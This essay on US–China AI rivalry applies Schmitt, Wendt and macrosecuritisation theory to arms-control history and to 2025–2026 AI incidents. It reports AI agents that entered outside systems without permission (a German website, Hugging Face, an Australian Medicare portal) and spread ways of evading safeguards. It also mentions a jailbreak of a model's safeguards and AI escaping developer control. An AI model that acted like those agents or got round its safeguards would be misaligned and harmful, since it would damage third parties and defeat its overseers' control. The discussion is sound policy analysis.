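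Her distinction only partly fits relations between states. Adversaries in a democracy share a constitution and expect to take turns in power. The United States and China share the United Nations Charter and many treaties, but no common electorate chooses between them. Governments can still take the attitude of adversaries, opposing each other's political systems and AI policies without questioning each other's right to exist.

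In *Social Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (1999) bases a theory about states on whether they accept each other's right to exist. He argues that the lack of a world government does not by itself make states hostile, and that their behavior depends on whether they mostly see each other as enemies, rivals or friends. Enemies do not accept each other's right to exist as free states and do not voluntarily limit their violence. Rivals accept that right but may still use limited force to settle a dispute. Friends settle their disputes without force and help each other against outside threats.

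Even enemies share some knowledge, including how to communicate threats and arrange a surrender. Wendt thinks that enemies rarely turn this knowledge into formal rules, and that international law and organisations exist mainly among states that are rivals or friends. The AI examples below apply his theory to cases he did not discuss.

| Role | Agreements that fit | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
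| Enemy | Truces, warnings and unwritten restraint, which last while both sides fear the alternative | A private message that an AI intrusion was an accident |
| Rival | Written, reciprocal rules that leave each side's forces and secrets largely intact | An incident channel, or an exchange of testing methods |
| Friend | Shared institutions, pooled information and help against third parties | Joint testing of advanced models with access to sensitive results |

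Schmitt's recognised enemies belong in the middle row because they accept each other's existence and follow common rules. Much of the argument over whether enemies can cooperate is therefore about what "enemy" means. People who say enemies cannot cooperate usually mean Wendt's enemy, though even that enemy can keep a truce.

States' reasons for keeping an agreement matter as well as the role. Wendt distinguishes states that follow a rule because they are forced to, because it benefits them or because they think it is right. States that comply under force stop when the pressure ends, and those that comply for benefit stop when the drawbacks become too great. Rivals would most likely maintain an AI incident channel because it benefits them. Both sides could be expected to use it for small incidents, but they might not send an honest alert if it meant admitting to a serious weakness.

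Walker, He and Feng criticise Wendt for not specifying the roles themselves or how states move from one to another. This is a serious gap for diplomats, who would like to know whether signing a small agreement helps turn an enemy into a rival, since rivals can sign more than enemies can.

### Whether "rival" fits the United States and China

The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The word "race" could describe either competition, as Schmitt understood it, or a conflict between enemies. An ordinary race resembles his idea of competition, since a runner wants to finish first and has no reason to kill the others. But if leaders in Beijing believed that losing would leave China permanently at the mercy of American AI, or leaders in Washington believed the reverse, the loser's independence would be at stake and the race would begin to look like enmity.

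Each country has also gathered partners. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, with partners including Japan and South Korea, to secure the supplies AI depends on, from minerals to chips. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the same year and has since launched it in Shanghai. Xiao writes that some people in American policy circles see the organization as China's answer to Pax Silica, and that this view has strengthened the impression that the two countries are competing over who will govern AI.

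Schmitt wrote that a league of nations that is not universal matters politically only if it is an actual or potential alliance. Pax Silica does not claim to be universal and selects partners it can rely on for supplies. The Chinese organisation calls for worldwide cooperation, so Schmitt would have suspected it of being a coalition under a universal name. Yet there is little sign that either group is an alliance in his sense, because supplying minerals or attending a conference on AI does not commit a country to fight. If a country can belong to both groups without either side treating it as a traitor, the groups are partnerships and have not become camps of friends and enemies.

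When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, he told him, "You're my friend, and we have a very special relationship," according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had moved to further restrict China's access to the technology behind AI, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week as the meeting. Schmitt's distinction allows for this, because a personal friend can lead a public enemy. Trump added that the two countries would never have a problem while he and Xi were in charge, which is a weak assurance for an agreement meant to outlast them. In the same article, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that the summit would not change the American choice to compete strategically with China.

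The personal warmth could still have practical value. In an AI incident, leaders on good terms may answer the phone sooner and believe more of what they hear, which could matter as much as the legal text.

"Rival" fits the relationship better than "enemy" in Wendt's sense. The two governments recognise each other, trade on a large scale and publish their agreements, which would be surprising between states that denied each other's right to exist. Their hostile measures are mostly sanctions, export controls and product bans. Xiao reports that Washington increasingly treats China's frontier AI as a strategic threat, and that Alibaba stopped its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported a backdoor in it. These steps protect one side or slow the other down, and none is meant to end the other as a state.

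Taiwan is the main reason to doubt that the United States and China are rivals rather than enemies. A war over the island is a real possibility, so by Schmitt's test they are at least potential enemies. Taiwan also weakens the case for calling them rivals because Beijing claims the island as its own territory and can regard American military support for it as a denial of Chinese sovereignty. The two countries may therefore behave as rivals over most AI incidents but as enemies over one that hits military systems during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Negotiators who expect this would be wise to agree in calm times on how alerts will work in such a crisis, when neither side will be inclined to believe the other's.

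### Readers of Schmitt in both countries

In 1989 the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought Schmitt was unlikely to become very influential in the English-speaking world. Some twenty years later, Teschke wrote in *Decisions and Indecisions* that this prediction looked naive. Schmitt's influence in America had begun much earlier, through Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, who criticised Schmitt's idea of the political in 1933 but also absorbed some of it. More recent American readers have turned to Schmitt on executive power and emergencies. *Reading Schmitt in Beijing*, a 2020s *Foreign Affairs* essay by Benn Steil, is mainly about the United States. In it, Steil calls Schmitt illiberalism's answer to Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who argued that liberal democracy had won the contest of ideas.

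In China, the philosopher Liu Xiaofeng did much to make Schmitt known, and the legal scholar Jiang Shigong has drawn on him in writing about sovereignty and Hong Kong. *The Friend and the Enemy*, a paper partly from Tongji University in Shanghai, concludes that Schmitt's model enemy was American liberalism, because it claimed to be valid for the whole world. The paper interprets Schmitt and finds a fatal flaw in his theology, so it is not a statement of Chinese policy.

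Schmitt gives these readers an argument for distrusting the other country's universalist language. A reader in Beijing can apply it to American talk of a free world, and a reader in Washington can apply it to a Chinese organisation that offers AI cooperation to everyone. This does not show that officials in either capital negotiate with Schmitt in mind, since politicians suspected their rivals of using fine words to hide their interests long before he wrote.

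## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Even if Schmitt was right to suspect people who speak for humanity, governments still have to decide what to do about a danger that could reach everyone. One response is macrosecuritisation, in which the referent object (the thing to be protected) is larger than a state. Rival governments have little to agree on when each is protecting its nation from the other, but they at least identify the same threat if both want to protect humanity from AI systems.

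### Why nations are easier to rally than humanity

Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the concept in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* to fill a gap in their own theory. The Copenhagen School had mostly studied the middle level of world politics, where states, nations and similar groups face each other, and had paid less attention to individuals and to the international system as a whole. It focused on the middle level because groups of that size easily construct each other as threats, and because people who speak about security at the other levels struggle to find an audience.

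Leaders can usually win support for protecting a nation more easily than for protecting humanity. If they warn about a neighbouring country, that country may respond with more troops and harsher speeches, which seem to confirm the warning and strengthen national unity on both sides. Humanity has no rival neighbour, a threat such as a virus doesn't react to warnings, and no parliament votes on humanity's behalf. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of an authority above the state that could make a claim to protect humanity succeed. National claims also have a legal advantage. In many countries, declaring a national emergency immediately gives officials extra powers, whereas an international declaration of a climate emergency gives nobody any.

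In a passage that Lewis-Jones quotes, Buzan and Wæver wrote that the global level had "rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale" but might become more attractive as circumstances changed.

Macrosecuritisation can concern a group larger than a nation but smaller than humanity. Buzan and Wæver's examples include the Cold War and the war on terrorism as well as the campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change. Cold War leaders claimed to defend the free world or socialism, but each side was the threat to the other. Only a claim about physical danger to humanity or the planet gives rivals a common threat. An American official who wants to save the free world from Chinese AI is appealing to something larger than the nation, but that appeal brings an agreement with China no closer.

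Large claims of this kind can reorganise smaller ones. *Greenland in Arctic Security*, by Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad, describes how the confrontation between NATO and the Warsaw Pact affected a few hunting families in north-west Greenland. The United States built Thule Air Base there, which limited Danish sovereignty over the island, and the authorities then forced the local Inughuit to move, which threatened their livelihoods and group identity. Governments can also use a global claim for national purposes. After the September 2001 attacks, Chinese officials who had described unrest in Xinjiang as separatism began to present it as part of the worldwide struggle against terrorism.

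National and global framings can therefore support each other, with good or bad results. They conflict when a measure that would protect everyone requires a state to give up something it relies on against a rival. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that security for humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as in their own national interest. They should, since no nation would survive the end of civilisation. Yet nuclear powers protect themselves with weapons that could end it. Lewis-Jones cites a war game about an American–Chinese conflict over Taiwan in which three of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties.

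### Ten attempts to protect humanity

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wanted to know why threats to everybody's survival so seldom take priority over all others, as they should if security policy is about survival. His dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), examines ten subjects that scientists, campaigners or politicians had presented as threats to humanity: the international control of atomic energy, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. He studied three in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

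Sears counts an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger. By this standard, the efforts on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, ozone depletion and nuclear winter succeeded at least in part, and the other six failed.

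Sears's explanation centres on the great powers. In his abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, he argues that they jointly decide such matters because no world authority can act for humanity. Inside each of them, people who want to protect humanity compete with people who want to protect the nation. If those who want to protect humanity persuade their governments, the great powers may reach a consensus. If those who want to protect the nation do, each government puts its own power first, and "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears names three conditions that affect the outcome: how stable the distribution of power between states is, which framing each domestic group wants and how much influence it has over the government, and what political leaders believe about the threat.

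Ten cases is a small sample, and the conclusion about AI could only be provisional. The framing may also result from a leader's interests and explain little by itself, since a leader who expects to gain from a new weapon will already find the national argument more persuasive. The two detailed cases with known outcomes show how hard it is to separate framing from interest.

### The failure to control atomic energy

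Before the attack on Hiroshima, scientists on the American bomb project warned that an arms race would follow unless governments agreed on international control. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly, in its first resolution, created a commission to work on such control. That March a group led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The group didn't trust inspection alone, because a country could use the same materials and many of the same plants for power stations and bombs. Under the proposal, only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, so the discovery of any national mine would serve as a warning.

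President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His speech is an especially clear example of a securitising move on behalf of humanity, because an authoritative speaker described a mortal danger and offered a way out.

The plan was less universal than the speech. Baruch had added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then discuss controls, with the veto intact.

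Each sequence protected the country that proposed it. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed without any means of checking whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret. In July, while the commission was still negotiating, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

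The episode fits Sears's argument well, because both governments spoke about humanity while bargaining for their national interests. But Joseph Stalin had his own bomb programme and spies inside the American one, and may never have considered giving up the weapon, so the plan might have failed even if the talk about humanity had been more sincere.

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) gives a different reason for the failure. People who try to protect humanity often end up attacking the system of sovereign states, because their proposed remedy would take power away from it. Policymakers within that system then tend to "eternalize" the danger, which means they come to see it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. The article finds this pattern in the atomic debates of the 1940s and in climate negotiations between 1987 and 1992. If this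 is right, the size of a request to governments matters as much as the language used to justify it. An AI incident channel would require governments only to pass on messages, a much smaller request than Baruch's proposal that they hand over an industry.

### A treaty that succeeded and a programme that grew

The Biological Weapons Convention began with a modest British proposal in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, on which talks were stuck. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons the following year and ordered the destruction of American stocks without waiting for other countries to act. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and governments signed it in April 1972. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction.

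The national security argument against the treaty was weak. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the army that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A ban would also discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing. Unlike Truman, Nixon could therefore serve both humanity and the American military with little harm to either.

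In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to a fellow researcher, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspection system that might have exposed the programme. The danger grew even though the great powers had agreed on the threat and on extraordinary action against it.

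Ozone is a better example of success, though governments seem to have handled it more as ordinary policy than as an emergency. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They later tightened the limits, and the layer has begun to recover. Keeping the chemicals offered no military advantage, and the main producers could develop substitutes. Officials relied mainly on production limits, timetables, trade rules and payments to poorer countries, so the case may show that states can protect humanity without treating the subject as a security matter for very long.

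Belfield also suggests a case that Sears left out. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit anti-ballistic missiles, which were central to their military rivalry. They still feared each other, but each had reason to think that a race to build defences would provoke more offensive missiles and leave it no safer. A national framing can therefore produce restraint if both governments conclude that they cannot win the race.

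### One safeguard and one race

Some AI safety measures resemble the ozone treaty, while others resemble atomic control. The two examples below apply Sears's argument to situations he did not study.

Suppose a Chinese developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with making a dangerous pathogen, and tests the refusals before release. The developer may only want to comply with Chinese law and protect Chinese lives. Americans are still safer, because a terrorist anywhere might have used the model and an epidemic would spread across borders. The safeguard gives China no military advantage over the United States. An American official could use the same facts to defend an agreement on such safeguards to Congress as national defence and to the United Nations as protection for humanity.

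American and British-style policy writing already links protecting the nation with protecting humanity. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) classes an AI system that escapes its developer's control, and perhaps creates a biological weapon, as a national security threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, also discusses bioterrorism and loss of control as national security issues. Each country also has a selfish reason to care about the other's safeguards. If either one releases a capable model that anyone can download and use without protections, terrorists can choose that model, and the other country's safeguards won't stop them.

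Suppose the American armed forces let an AI system choose targets with less human checking, because they expect China to do the same and fear being slower. The Chinese armed forces see this and follow, and the Americans lose their brief advantage. Both countries now have weapons that could misread a situation and fire before a commander understood what was happening, and both have shortened their testing to keep up. Every official involved can honestly claim to have been protecting the nation. To stop, one side would have to slow down before it could be sure that the other had. Baruch and Gromyko could not solve this same problem of sequence.

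The examples differ in whether a country gains or loses when its rival copies them. The United States gains if China copies its biological safeguards and loses if China copies its autonomous weapons. Many AI measures fall between the two. A tool that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own systems or attack someone else's, so its owner may want a rival to have the results but not the tool.

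*Superintelligence Strategy* also complicates the idea that national framings always lead to a race. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each great power knows that rivals would sabotage its AI projects if it tried to gain lasting dominance. The proposal aims at restraint and, much like the 1972 missile agreement, relies on fear between states. Governments would have to recognise which projects are bids for dominance, and they might easily mistake an accident for sabotage.

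### The dispute over Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI would soon match and then greatly exceed human ability, and that the American government would take charge of its development in something like the Manhattan Project. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and to protect its AI laboratories from Chinese spies.

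Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, replied the following month with Sears's argument. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to the danger that advanced AI posed to humanity, while three described a race with China. Aschenbrenner had also written that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner had presented China as the threat instead of AI, and that presenting the race as inevitable would help to start it.

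Word counts are a crude measure, particularly for an essay meant to influence Washington. Aschenbrenner also worried about losing control of AI. He thought researchers could probably solve the technical problem within months if the United States was far enough ahead to pause. A lead of a year or two would let it spend perhaps six extra months on safety, which a two-month lead would not allow. On this view, competing with China is a way to gain time to protect everyone.

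Futerman doubted that a government would use the time that way. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and American officials later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Security agencies that have spent years treating a lead as essential to survival may not give up part of it once they have it. He added that if AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner suggested, a rival would have a motive to attack before the AI was ready. This seems to be the strongest part of the critique, because it follows from Aschenbrenner's own assumptions.

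In reply, some readers agreed with Futerman that Aschenbrenner had not proved a national race inevitable, but saw no proof that a humanity framing was feasible either. One thought political opposition to AI safety would be so strong under a second Trump administration that only people from the national security world could persuade the administration to act. Futerman shared some of this pessimism, but argued that testing, standards and other ordinary measures would remain available and that a security race would undermine them too. He was more hopeful about AI than about climate change because a pause would disrupt far fewer people's lives than giving up fossil fuels, and because AI companies had already publicly acknowledged that their products might endanger humanity, which would make the danger harder for them to deny later. He also thought states could agree more easily to forgo superintelligence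 than to give up nuclear weapons, since none of them had built superintelligence yet.

The reader who looked to the national security world also challenged Futerman's use of Sears's definition of macrosecuritisation failure, which includes a failure to deal with the threat. Because of this, Futerman had written that a victory for the national framing is "definitionally" dangerous. But a definition cannot show that one thing causes another. Futerman conceded that he had worded this badly. He also called the definition "quite slippery" and could imagine macrosecuritisation failing while governments still took effective action. The reader replied that such a definition would only confuse the discussion.

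The objection weakens Sears's conclusion but does not refute it. Three questions need separate answers in each case: whether the great powers accept that humanity is threatened, whether they take extraordinary measures, and whether the danger falls. On biological weapons, they accepted the threat and took extraordinary measures, but the danger did not fall. On ozone, the danger fell with few extraordinary measures. The remaining causal claim is that governments preoccupied with a rival do less about a shared danger than they otherwise would. Atomic energy supports this claim, but the 1972 missile agreement is an exception.

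Both men were also arguing about large measures, such as a pause in development or a government AI project. The September 2026 incident channel is a smaller measure. The American and Chinese governments agreed on it without first deciding whether AI or the other country was the greater threat, which suggests that small agreements can be reached without the consensus that Sears thought necessary for large ones.

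### When the danger becomes permanent

Sears attributed failure mainly to rivalry. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article by the political scientist Matthew Rendall in the *European Journal of International Relations*, adds an explanation based on time. Rendall examines how governments adopt a technology that threatens humanity and why they then keep it.

In 1946 people still disagreed about whether the atomic bomb threatened humanity's existence, or called for a step as drastic as international control. Truman was only half persuaded. By the time most people recognised the danger, armed forces, alliances and industries had grown up around the weapons, which made them difficult and expensive to get rid of. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

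Nuclear weapons also have a visible benefit. Many believe that deterrence makes major wars less frequent, though any war that did break out could be far worse. The chance of disaster in a given year may be small, so relying on deterrence looks good to whoever is in office, but it looks bad over many generations because deterrence will eventually fail. The people who benefit impose most of the expected harm on other countries and on people not yet born.

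Rendall finds little sign that the public makes this calculation cynically. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war might well kill them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems. American research from 1986 suggested two reasons: people saw nuclear war, unlike unemployment, as a problem for the distant future, and they thought they could do nothing about it.

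Whether AI will follow this pattern depends on how long the danger lasts. If researchers have to solve the problem of controlling very capable AI only once, humanity faces a single period of danger. If each new generation of systems brings the danger back, governments could keep accepting a small risk for a large and immediate benefit. Rendall quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about AI, comparing companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. The climbers get five times as much money at each rung, but if anyone reaches the top, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is.

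This argument applies even to countries that trust each other, since friendly governments also want immediate benefits. It gives negotiators a reason to hurry but no basis for deciding how much to ask for. An early agreement may have to start small because many people still doubt the danger it addresses. Small steps could then replace stronger ones while the technology becomes harder to give up.

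### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that the humanity framing has problems beyond the difficulty of getting states to adopt it. They respond to an earlier article in which Sears proposed "existential security", a security policy that would take humanity as its referent object. They welcome the attempt to think about security and existential risk together, but argue that changing the referent object does not make security politics harmless.

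The first worry about appeals to humanity is who counts as part of it. Europeans have at times excluded whole peoples from "humanity" or "civilisation" and treated them as savages. Speaking of a single endangered humanity can also hide that some groups create most of the danger and others are the most exposed to it.

Hobson and Corry also worry about how far the measures would reach. Corry distinguishes threats from risks. An emergency aimed at a particular threat can end when the threat does, but the conditions that create risks are everywhere. If governments treat every condition that might lead to humanity's end as an emergency, the emergency could last indefinitely. Hobson and Corry point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which he considers worldwide surveillance as a protection against inventions that could let a few people destroy civilisation.

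Somebody has to decide what threatens humanity and what to do about it. Hobson and Corry fear that a small security elite from the powerful countries would make these decisions and present its own interests as everyone's. They also think talk of planetary security may bring with it the idea of a planetary state.

Sears had recognized part of the problem in a 2020 message that Belfield quotes. He asked who defines humanity and for what ends, and admitted that his own work had obscured differences between people.

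The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, one of Sears's own successes, shows what Hobson and Corry have in mind. It opens with the devastation that a nuclear war would bring to all mankind, and it probably slowed the spread of the bomb, which made almost everyone safer. It also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, with only a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, and barred all other members from having any. China, one of the five, condemned the treaty as discriminatory for years and did not join until 1992.

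An AI agreement between the United States and China could turn out the same way. If the two governments agreed, in humanity's name, that nobody may train a model above a certain size without their approval, they might prevent a catastrophe and would certainly protect their own lead. A company in India or Brazil would have reason to suspect that protecting this lead was a motive, even if the two governments sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe. A channel for reporting incidents or an exchange of biological safeguards raises this problem much less, because neither requires other countries to give anything up. Larger agreements would need to give those countries some say in the rules and a way to check that the United States and China follow them too.

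## Events and interests that trigger the security framing

Sears tried to explain why governments so often protect the nation when the danger is to everyone, but his theory helps less with timing. Within one week in September 2026, one American official described one AI problem as theft by Chinese developers and another as the fault of an American company's managers. Writers on such shifts often say that something "triggered" the security framing, but they use the word for three different things.

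A trigger can be a sudden event, such as a break-in by an AI agent; a standing condition, such as the military usefulness of AI or an existing rivalry; or a person or company that benefits when others accept the framing. All three can be present in the same case, so it helps to distinguish them.

### Conditions already in place

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications that use the phrase "AI cold war", along with official and think-tank documents. Writers who accept the phrase treat AI as a security matter because most AI innovations are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. They add that these innovations spread through ordinary industries and are harder to keep within a border than missiles, and that governments and defence contractors already spend heavily on military AI.

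The US National Security Strategy of 2017 called China a "strategic competitor", and He and Heeks trace the term "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. They distinguish this term from milder talk of an "AI race". A race can be purely commercial, but "cold war" and "arms race" present the other state as a threat serious enough to need exceptional measures.

Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, describes the change as it looked from Beijing. In Xiao's account, American policymakers first saw AI as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition, and finally as a national security priority. Xiao calls this a structural turn, or "securitization."

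Dual use explains less of the security framing than is often claimed. AI already had military uses ten years ago, when, as Xiao recalls, researchers from both countries went to the same conferences and discussed safety and ethics together. Since then, the rivalry and the power of AI systems have changed much more than dual use has. These conditions explain why officials can always describe an AI problem as a national threat, but not why they do so for some events and not others.

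### DeepSeek and Mythos

An AI system can alarm governments by being much more capable than they expected. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed about as well as some leading American ones. The release had harmed nobody, but He and Heeks report that Washington treated it as a "wake-up call", and that policy analysts and technology executives vowed that America must win the AI race, or the AI war. They named China as the danger and wanted tighter control of chips, because officials believed that DeepSeek had evaded American export restrictions through earlier purchases, shell companies and rented data centres abroad. There is no sign that the release started or stopped any talks on AI safety.

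This framing predates the release of R1. On 13 January, a week before the release, the outgoing Biden administration announced new limits on AI chip exports. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying the limits would keep the technology "out of the hands of our foreign adversaries".

DeepSeek also did not lead to steadily tighter export controls. The US government never enforced the January rule. In November 2025 it suspended for a year the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. In return, China agreed to suspend its own export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). A month later, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chips if the United States received a 25 percent payment, according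 to another law firm, Covington (2026).

A government that thinks a sale endangers the nation's survival would not normally allow it in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The administration could answer that the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, and that it still bars sales of the best ones to China. That defence is reasonable, but it describes a trade-off between profit and risk of the kind governments make in ordinary policy.

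Anthropic caused a different kind of alarm in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The company did not release it to the public. It gave access to about 200 organisations, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected organisations.

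On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

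*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended putting national security first, writing that some things were more important than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation" in a post quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

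A jailbreak is a fault in a product that an American criminal can exploit as easily as a foreign one. Yet the order applied to foreigners, and a British researcher lost access on the same terms as a Chinese one, most likely because export law was the tool the Commerce Department had. If so, the Paris School explains the episode better than the Copenhagen School, because officials took an extraordinary step with hardly any public argument about survival, and using export law turned a safety problem into a problem of foreign access.

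Anthropic had already quarrelled with the administration by refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term officials usually keep for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Hostility to the company may therefore have played a part in the June order. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, so the capabilities of the new systems probably mattered too.

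The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 30 June. In a letter cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. Fable became available to the public again, but Mythos only to vetted American organisations. Trump and Xi met in May and again in September, and the order had no visible effect on their plans.

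### AI agents in other people's systems

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several American companies disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside systems without permission. OpenAI's agents caused the best-known incidents. In May and June, a group of them took over a German programmers' website. In July, during a security test, others broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data. In June or July (news reports differ), another entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

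American politicians had no foreign culprit to blame for the Hugging Face break-in. Henrys reports in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory safety testing and incident disclosure, and for international cooperation. Bessent said the incident was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", in an interview reported in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

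Researchers disagreed about this too. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, complained that talk of a rogue AI deflected some of the blame from the company, since people had decided to switch off specific safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University replied, in effect, that the system had still shown more autonomy than anyone had seen in a language model used for hacking. KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* quotes both. They could both be right, but the emphasis matters for diplomacy. A government can deal with a careless company through its own liability law, but systems that are hard to control give it a reason to talk to other countries.

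In Australia, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported that the government set up a task force to investigate and to check its own network security. Albanese was particularly annoyed that OpenAI said nothing until 10 September and then wrote to a department's general email address. An inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge the company, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (KBIA, 2026). Richard Marles, the defence minister, called the breach a warning about technology developed "without safeguards and without guardrails".

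None of them claimed that Australia's survival was at stake. The portal held aggregate figures, which Marles described as not particularly sensitive. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, suggested that governments start by enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion. Australia treated a foreign company's entry into a government system largely as an ordinary policy matter. It helped that little was lost, that OpenAI admitted what had happened, and that the company came from an allied country. The government might have reacted quite differently to an agent from a Chinese company, but there is no comparable case.

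China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article on the German incident on 17 September that mostly warned about the threat from the AI agents, although it could easily have used the incident against the United States. The article stressed how quickly groups of agents could spread ways of evading safeguards and criticised the companies involved for not disclosing the details promptly, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*.

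Other Chinese voices used the Hugging Face break-in to compare the two countries. American models had refused to help the company analyse the attack, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who took this as evidence that technology blockades do not work. The state news agency wrote that the model had "saved the day", but according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, Hugging Face seems to have used it mostly to investigate afterwards. The same article found that a newspaper run by China's science ministry covered the affair in neutral, technical language.

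Americans also made the comparison. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) summarised fears that safeguards on American models would drive customers to Chinese ones. Both sides used the accident to argue about whose products and policies were better. Schmitt would have called this competition, since neither side presented the other as an enemy.

Bessent proposed the incident channel on 20 September, two months after the break-in became public, and uncontrollable agents were among the topics for later talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would likely be used if an agent entered systems in either country without authorisation. The accidents therefore seem to have shaped what the governments discussed. It is less certain that they caused the talks, because the leaders had already planned to meet.

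### Theft, spying and the November chip rule

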